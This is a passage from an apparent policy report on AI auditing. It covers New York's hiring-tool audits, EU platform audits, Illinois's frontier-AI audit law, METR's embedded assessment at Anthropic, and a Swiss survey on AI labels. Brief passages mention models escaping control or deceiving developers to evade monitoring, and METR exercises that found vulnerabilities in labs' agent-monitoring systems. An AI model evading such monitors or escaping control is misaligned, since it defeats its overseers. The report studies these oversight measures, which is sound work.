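Some of the audits also had mistakes that a careful reader could spot. Auditors are supposed to divide each group's rate by the highest rate, so no impact ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did. In some tables, the selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants printed beside it. About one report in six used test data, some of which could not show anything about how the tool treats people. One auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random-number generator, and another's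 test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

An audit can also follow the rules but reveal little about the employer that posted it, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue's tools that appeared to share some results. This may be legal, but an applicant to JetBlue could not learn from the company's audit how JetBlue's own applicants had fared.

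Companies nonetheless drew broad conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that no biases influenced its screening, although the public version of the audit did not say how many applicants were in each group. One audit firm gave tools a "pass" in reports that lacked demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published report in which that firm had failed a tool.

### Enforcement in New York

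The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible for the law, waited for complaints. In its guide, the department asks people to name the tool and its type when they complain, which is hard for an applicant whose employer never disclosed using one.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the agency.

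The agency had also reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Employers had posted these audits publicly, so better access can't explain the difference. The Comptroller blamed the agency's procedures, because the agency's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Reviewing posted audits also can't identify employers that failed to get a required audit.

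The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. The demonstrations could matter most, because they would let someone other than the employer judge whether the law applies.

The agency also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), Levine made algorithmic decision-making an early priority, and the mayor has given the agency more money and staff. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency asks. The law firm defends companies in such investigations, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. Still, if employers follow the advice, more of them will have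 to decide in writing whether the law covers them.

### The European Union's platform audits

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Much of what the auditor checks has little to do with AI, such as how the platform handles complaints about illegal content. But the audit also covers recommender systems, the algorithms that decide which posts or videos a user sees. A platform must explain the main criteria its recommender uses and offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling the user. Every year it must also assess the risks its systems create, for example to elections or to children, and take steps to reduce them.

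On paper, the platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer written and oral questions, and refrain from hampering or unduly influencing the audit. A platform that withheld relevant research from its auditor, as Facebook's civil-rights auditors said Facebook had done, would probably be breaking the law.

The auditor then gives one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Anything less than "positive" must come with recommendations and a timetable. Auditors may decline to give an opinion or leave part of the system unexamined, but they have to explain why in the report. This rule is useful because readers can easily mistake an unexamined question for a clean result, a mistake that HireVue's press release encouraged.

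Under the EU's rule, a platform that gets recommendations from its auditors has one month to write an audit implementation report describing what it will do about them. It can refuse a recommendation, but it has to give its reasons in writing and describe any other steps it has taken to fix the problem.

The company must publish both documents within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential information and anything that could weaken its security, endanger public security or harm users. However, the European Commission and the national regulator get the complete versions and the reasons for each removal, so they can learn more from the audit than the public can. The Commission can also demand access to a platform's data and algorithms, so it does not have to rely on the auditor's findings alone.

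The audit still checks compliance, so an auditor can confirm that a platform assessed the risks to children and took steps to reduce them even if children are still being harmed. Judging whether those steps were good enough also takes more discretion than calculating an impact ratio, which leaves more room for leniency.

Hartmann and colleagues doubt that paid auditors will provide enough scrutiny, and cite a warning that platforms could use their market power against the auditors. The Digital Services Act also gives approved researchers access to platform data, and Hartmann and colleagues would extend this access to campaign groups and investigative journalists. The results of Twitter's bounty are a good argument for their proposal.

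Hartmann and colleagues are more critical of the EU's AI Act, a separate law that covers AI products. It generally lets the makers of high-risk systems assess their own products before selling them, which they count as a form of internal auditing, and it gives outside researchers no right to access the model or its data. The Act classes hiring software as high-risk, so its makers can generally assess it themselves in the EU, while New York City requires an outside audit.

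### Illinois and the frontier developers

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The bill, SB 315, had passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. It covers Anthropic and OpenAI, and both supported it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers.

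The law requires audits of companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It does not cover models trained with less computing, however capable they are. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. Lawmakers postponed them from 2027, according to the local news report *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

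From 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The plan must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight.

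The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with these duties and assesses its internal controls. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. This resembles the secure rooms that Casper and colleagues proposed. But an auditor who can't take notes would have trouble supporting a critical finding, and another auditor would have trouble checking it.

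The company writes the plan it must follow. The law lists the topics the plan must cover, such as how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, but the company sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards. A company could adopt a weak plan, follow it and get a clean audit report. The report would be accurate, but readers could mistake it for evidence that the company's models were safe.

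Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and where possible it must describe and justify what it removed. The state also gets the redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact it. The law exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to see one sometimes. The EU's rule is clearer and better, because the regulator always receives the full text.

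The report must explain any material departure from the rules and may recommend improvements, which the company does not have to adopt. But a company violates the law if it breaks its own plan, so a critical audit could lead to a fine. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Private citizens cannot sue under the law.

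SB 315 also requires companies to report a serious incident to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. This requirement would probably not have applied to OpenAI's Medicare breach, even if the breach had been in Illinois, because the law's definition of a serious incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The yearly audit covers only the section of the law on safety plans and related publications, not incident reporting.

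### Finding the auditors

Before the House vote, NetChoice (2026), a technology industry group, told legislators that the audit requirement was impossible to meet and that companies would face fines anyway. It argued that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models.

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), who support the law, raise the same difficulty in their column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, writing that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". Auditors must follow generally accepted standards and have experience of working with experts in frontier AI safety, but they need no licence, and no board can discipline them. The big accounting firms can check a company against a written plan and hire technical experts, but they still have to work that expertise into an auditing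 method that meets the required standards. Specialist AI laboratories have the expertise, but they test models and don't certify compliance. Many also have research relationships with the developers. The law forbids a financial interest, so a laboratory that works with a developer without one might still qualify, although the column takes the law to forbid research relationships.

Malackowski and Malackowski don't think the gap is a reason to drop the law. They compare the law with the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which in their account built a profession of company auditors, and with Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products. They expect AI auditing to develop the same way. They co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit if it did.

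New York's experience suggests that NetChoice is wrong about the supply of auditors. Local Law 144 did not require licences either, and Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 firms doing the audits within about 16 months. Frontier developers can pay far more than an employer with one hiring tool, so auditors will probably take the work. The greater danger is that the first Illinois audits will resemble many of New York's, with each firm inventing its own method and nobody checking the results. SB 315 does not require any agency to inspect the auditors.

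Other lawmakers have started by focusing on auditors. In October 2026 the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* described two California bills and one in Virginia as enacted. The coalition advised legislators on some of these measures. California's SB 813 tells a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditing organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797, which DLA Piper (2026) lists as SB 384, orders a study of whether and how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in 2027. None of the three requires developers to have an audit. In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would require audits of large developers and license auditors federally. Illinois's SB 315 already allows for a similar federal law, because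 it lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state designates as equivalent, provided that law also requires independent audits.

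## Outside evaluators inside AI companies: METR at Anthropic and the White House accord

Illinois will not require audits of frontier AI developers until 2028, but Anthropic has already let outsiders check its work. In August 2026 the company published its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks on the same question with access to internal data and published its findings on 5 November. METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's report, so it could tell the public where the public version differed from it.

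### Who METR is and who pays for it

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on course to lose control of them. It has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR says it is funded mainly by donations. Its donors include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

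METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free tokens from the companies (the units of text by which developers measure and bill the use of their models), and it needs a company's permission to see anything that isn't public. This puts METR somewhere between a contracted auditor and an independent one. Anthropic pays it no fee, but it chose METR, agreed terms with it and could stop cooperating.

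Donors could also influence the findings. Many of METR's supporters presumably worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and a group whose mission is to publish evidence of such risks has some reason to find them.

### One report in two versions

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, rated the danger from automated research "low". The danger is that AI models speed up AI development so much that people can no longer manage the risks. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company also disclosed that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into its production systems. The company said AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

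Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes its two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the cause must plausibly be AI doing research, rather than more computing power or other inputs. Cotra works for METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

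In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the sample and to the wording and coarseness of the questions, and its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

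By August, Anthropic had another difficulty because its best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company kept its "low" rating but with less confidence.

The private version was less definite about the speed-up than the public one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that readers would have learned more if Anthropic had called this roughly two.

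METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said it was plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by then.

Nobody can measure research speed finely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public wording was accurate about its central estimate, but it gave readers more confidence than the evidence supported. The staff who wrote the report had recorded this doubt and shared it with METR. Under the discovery-times-disclosure formula, they did well on discovery and badly on disclosure, and METR's review partly made up for the poor disclosure.

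### How METR made its estimate

METR published a much larger piece of work the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic paid METR nothing but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

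The data covered each main stage of training and the computing power it used. METR also received test scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage from the assessment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to run the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records for their scores.

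The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. METR could place models that Anthropic had never released on the same timeline as public ones by using the day they became available to most employees.

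| What METR looked at | Speed since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

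The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. The second row of the table shows a more basic problem, which is that a claim that progress has doubled assumes a point gained at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point gained lower down. A benchmark index has no natural unit to guarantee this, and most of METR's alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

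METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. A slow period before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger.

The newer, unreleased models made a lasting acceleration in progress look more likely. With only the public models, Mowshowitz writes, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. An auditor with black-box access to only Anthropic's public products could not have seen the evidence from the newer models.

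METR's restriction to "well-specified tasks" also matters because benchmarks mostly contain problems with clear answers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. In its summary line, AP (2026) omitted the restriction and reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

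### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. It called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure.

In interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more of them. But another named hiring as probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls very little weight. An experiment that takes an hour to set up may still have to wait days for a training run, and running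 12 times as many experiments may not teach a researcher 12 times as much.

Whether the 80% figure puts Anthropic over its threshold depends on the threshold's wording. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level, which is less than double. But as Cotra describes the policy, overall progress has to double and AI only has to be a plausible cause. On that reading, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

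Anthropic moved in the same direction within days. In the first week of November, it told investors in its S-1, the filing US securities law requires before a company sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. Anthropic said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

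Anthropic therefore did not concede METR's view that it had plausibly crossed the threshold by July. Its policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress, so the company could change its answer without admitting that its August report was wrong. It is also hard to tell whether METR changed Anthropic's mind. The first filing came out in the same week as the assessment, and lawyers have their own reason to disclose risks in an S-1, because a company that misleads investors can be sued. That may have encouraged more caution than a voluntary risk report does.

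### What Anthropic redacted and what readers can check

The terms of the assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

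Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The risk of speeding up other laboratories is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have, since a public explanation of how to accelerate AI research could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which of the two reasons accounts for a particular deletion.

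Readers can still check some of the argument. METR published the benchmark estimates, explained how they changed under other assumptions, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anyone can repeat the comparison, but only for the models Anthropic has released. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, the things that might stop research from speeding up further, so readers have to take METR's conclusion that there were no clear bottlenecks largely on trust.

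METR itself wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem. If a secret document contained a single clear number, an honest evaluator could report it and readers would lose little. But when the evidence is ambiguous, readers need to know how the evaluator weighed it, and another team with the same access might have weighed it differently.

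There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement here. It published the estimates that weakened its conclusion and disclosed that its team was not unanimous. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not just confirming what it already believed. One of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The case is a weaker test of whether METR could publish something Anthropic badly wanted to suppress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already argued publicly that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and investors may well like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast as before. METR's finding mildly embarrassed Anthropic over the wording of its August report. A finding that its models were unsafe to sell would have strained the arrangement much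 more.

Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should want the full report. A rule like the EU's for online platforms, which gives the regulator the complete audit and the public a redacted one, would get officials the full report with less confrontation. They could then check whether the redactions were justified without revealing the details to competitors.

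### Amodei's proposal and its critics

The assessment was already under way when Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging AI companies to slow down. To make a slowdown verifiable, he proposed that companies embed outside evaluators in their offices. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

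Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, called this view of the task "extremely naive". He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. But he also worried that auditors who get a badge and a desk, and go for drinks with the staff on Friday nights, start to see the staff as friends and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

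Chiodo thought that a company that reserves the right to redact material in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expected redaction decisions to be political and commercial rather than technical, whatever Amodei had promised. Both critics have some commercial interest in the subject, since tougher rules could bring work to Chiodo, who audits AI companies, and Edwards, who directs Pangloss Consulting. That is no reason to dismiss their objections, which would apply equally to auditors like Chiodo.

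Chiodo's two demands conflict to some extent. Auditors who question the staff for weeks will get to know them, and the more they rely on conversations, the more a good relationship matters. That relationship also matters for redaction, because a rule against redacting unfavourable findings protects the public only if the evaluators are willing to argue about each deletion.

Anthropic gave a fuller answer on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it would show the material to evaluators and let them share evidence and conclusions. It said evaluators should be experts in frontier models, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Besides METR, Anthropic was working with the evaluator SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture,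 and was in early discussions with several others, including the AI company Hugging Face.

Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions. That is a clear improvement on an earlier engagement, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could redact any part of their review or block it altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and some points of method after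 hearing the company's comments.

The comparison doesn't show that a veto is harmless. Jurkovic and colleagues had seen much less confidential material than the team that studied research speed, so Anthropic had less reason to delete anything. As an evaluator's access grows, the company will probably want to keep more of the results secret. METR's November assessment fits that pattern, since METR had unusually good access and the redactions were also unusually heavy.

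The assessment answered some of the objections better than others. METR got to question people, as Chiodo wanted, and Anthropic did not stop it from publishing a conclusion that contradicted the company's own report. But Chiodo and Edwards were right to expect redaction to be a serious problem. Nobody can yet judge the danger of capture, because the six embedded evaluators had been in place for only a few weeks.

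Chiodo also wants an audit team to include a counterpart for every role on the development team, on the principle that nobody can audit a job they don't know how to do. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic, which was too few to cover every role but enough to examine a single question in depth.

A second outside evaluator could at least re-check the work of one inside the company. In Gujarat's reformed pollution audits, a second team repeated some of the measurements, and false readings became much rarer. Anthropic could give another of its evaluators the same data on research speed and let it make its own estimate before seeing METR's. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

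One drawback of adding outside evaluators would be a larger risk of leaks, because each one gives attackers another place to look for sensitive information. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believed that they had not reached any sensitive information.

### How much assurance METR's work provides

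The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Much of what the company tells the auditor, whose conclusions mainly concern a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | Less of what the company states, because the auditor sees more non-public information and examines risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
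| 3 | Fewer assumptions again, across the company's systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Very little, because the auditor can rule out any deception by the company that would matter | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues published the scale ten months before METR's assessment, so placing the assessment on it is an inference. It seems to belong at the top of level 1, with some features of level 2. METR studied a question about the whole company, saw a great deal of non-public data and spoke to staff. But it examined only one kind of risk, and it depended on records that Anthropic had selected and could have refused to provide. If Anthropic had deliberately given METR false scores for an unreleased model, METR might have noticed an inconsistency, but it could not have run the model to check. The earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which used only Anthropic's report,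 is a much clearer example of level 1.

METR has also done work that depends less on what a company tells it. In March 2026 one of its staff finished a three-week attempt to defeat parts of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. An evaluator who gets past a monitoring system has direct evidence of a flaw. But the exercises were narrow in scope, and a failed attack would have shown only that these evaluators could not find a way through in the time they had.

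The embedded team could reach level 2 if employee-like access lets it look things up without asking first. Levels 3 and 4 would require ways to verify that the company's records are complete and genuine. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research on how to do this. They also accept that companies will redact public reports, but want boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators to receive the full versions. METR's president, Chris Painter, co-wrote the paper, so METR helped design the scale.

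Cotra, a researcher at METR, doubts that anyone is ready to audit this kind of risk, even with good access. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" is premature. An accountant can check a company's books because there are rules for keeping them. AI companies seldom make standardised claims about loss of control that can be proved or disproved, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra thinks that safety standards cannot develop while people have to rely on judgements they cannot inspect. This criticism is worth taking seriously because Cotra works for an organisation that does such evaluations, and METR's redacted assessment six weeks later illustrates the problem.

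### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, between Amodei's essay and METR's assessment, the White House released its Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed it. They pledged to monitor the risks of their models, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether those controls work, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

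The accord originally gave no dates. On 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force, the White House published the deadlines below, as listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
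| End of December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls on safety |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a cybersecurity assessment firm objects that the accord does not define who may do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep their pledges with audits of very different quality. A company might even hire the firm that helped design its controls, a conflict of interest that the EU's audit rules for online platforms are meant to prevent.

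Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, recommends accreditation, minimum qualifications and independent reviews of auditors' work. Those rules would favour firms like Schellman over newcomers and perhaps over research groups such as METR. Still, Desai is right about the gap, and recognises that established auditors lack some of the necessary skills. Technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance firms have experience checking a company's controls and evidence, and neither group can automatically do the other's job.

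It is unclear whether METR would count. The accord accepts "auditors or evaluators", and Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's new access. But under the December list, each company is to "hire" an auditor, and METR takes no payment. Because there is no agreed definition, Anthropic can probably decide whether it has already met the deadline.

The timetable also leaves little time for an audit. METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at a cooperative company. An auditor who started on 31 December and worked at the same pace would finish in the second half of March, about seven weeks after the deadline for the board committees to meet and review compliance.

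## Whom end-users want to award an AI label: a Swiss study

METR's assessment of Anthropic is public, but few Claude users will ever read it. Someone about to upload their medical history to an AI system needs a quicker way to learn whether anyone has checked the system. One option is a certification label, which shows the public that a product has passed an audit against set criteria, as labels on organic food do.

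In 2023, Scharowski and colleagues tested such a label on laypeople in Switzerland to find out whether end-users prefer internal or external audits. In their survey, 86% of respondents thought a government or a non-governmental organisation (NGO) should award the label, and only 5% named a company. The researchers concluded that "end-users favor independent auditors", a broader claim than their survey question supports.

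### The interviews and the survey

The researchers first interviewed 12 people for 60 to 90 minutes each. All had heard of AI but had never worked with it. They included students, a waitress, a bike messenger and a retired teacher. A market research agency then recruited 395 people for an online survey, and 302 remained after the researchers removed those who had answered carelessly. The sample matched the Swiss population by age and gender, though not necessarily by education or politics.

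Each respondent picked one high-stakes use of AI (diagnosing an illness, screening job applications or approving loans) and one low-stakes use (recommending music, planning a route or suggesting a price for a used car). For each use, they read a short description of an invented system, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust it and how willing they would be to use it.

Next they saw the Digital Trust Label, which the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, had developed for digital services in general. At a company's request, outside auditors check its service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction", which includes treating all users equally. A committee of auditing experts double-checks their report, and the company has to fix any faults before it gets the label, which lasts three years.

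Respondents answered several questions about the label, including an open-ended one on who should be responsible for awarding it. Finally, they rated the same two systems again, this time knowing that both had the label.

### Government first, companies last

The researchers sorted the 302 answers about who should award the label into four groups.

| Who should award the label | Answers | Share |
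|---|---|---|
| Government | 147 | 48.7% |
| NGO | 113 | 37.4% |
| Company | 16 | 5.3% |
| Other, such as an ethics committee or a consumer-protection body | 26 | 8.6% |

Respondents had no list to choose from, so their answers reflect what came to mind. Allowing for chance, support for companies among similar people is probably below 9%. The government's lead over NGOs is less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in thirty.

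The interviewees explained that they wanted auditors to have no financial ties to the companies whose products they label, and not to depend on them in any other way. The bike messenger wanted an outside body with the necessary knowledge, ideally an NGO "without any vested interest". Except for the remark about knowledge, these reasons have more to do with disclosure than with discovery.

Many of the audits that New York City, the European Union and Illinois require would not meet the interviewees' standard, because the audited company pays the auditor.

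Other studies have found a similar ranking. In an online experiment covering four kinds of AI decision, Blösser and Weihrauch's *A consumer perspective of AI certification* found that consumers approved most of government certifiers, then of non-profits, and least of for-profit ones. In Britain, Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) describes government-commissioned focus groups with 35 people. Participants wanted an independent body with technical expertise, and thought that checks by a profit-motivated developer alone would not be trustworthy. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a summary by a firm that sells AI services, reports that only one of 15 lay users interviewed for a 2026 study supported certification by private companies.

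Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, found that interviewees had mixed preferences between self-certification and third-party certification. One interviewee wanted something centralised, so that not everyone could invent their own label. Others thought that access to the certification framework would let them check for themselves whether it worked as they imagined. That is reasonable for someone with the skill and time to check, but most end-users have neither, and reading a company's criteria doesn't show whether the company met them.

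### Awarding a label and carrying out an audit

The Swiss question was about who should award a label, which is a different job from auditing. For the Digital Trust Label, auditors inspect the service, a committee reviews their work, and the foundation runs the scheme. A respondent who answered "government" might want civil servants to examine the software, or might accept a ministry issuing labels based on audits by accounting firms or even tests by the developer's own staff.

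"Company" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the developer or an auditing firm. If some of the 16 people in that group meant an auditing firm, fewer than 5% wanted developers to label their own products. But the ambiguity also means we can't tell from the survey what people think of contracted audits. Respondents may have rejected them or not thought of them.

A government is not always independent either. It has no share in a developer's profits, but it may be the developer's customer. A government that uses AI to decide who gets benefits would have a conflict of interest in labelling that system. The researchers did not ask respondents about such a case.

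The study's biggest gap is that nobody told respondents that outside auditors often see much less of a system than employees do. If the Swiss respondents had been asked to choose between an employee who can examine the training data but may not publish the results and an outsider who will publish everything but can only try the product, some would probably still have chosen the outsider, while others might have asked for an outsider with better access. That is close to the compromise Scharowski and colleagues propose, cooperative audits like the one at pymetrics.

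The study also had a small conflict of interest. The Swiss Digital Initiative, the foundation whose label the researchers were testing, gave them 2,500 Swiss francs towards a representative sample, and it would benefit from evidence that labels work. But the researchers state that they had no other link to the foundation, and they published their data and analysis code.

The study still shows that end-users are strongly reluctant to let companies vouch for AI products, and the interviews provide a clear reason. These findings are useful to anyone designing a label, but they don't establish that end-users would prefer an external audit to an internal one if they knew how the two differ.

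### What the label did to trust

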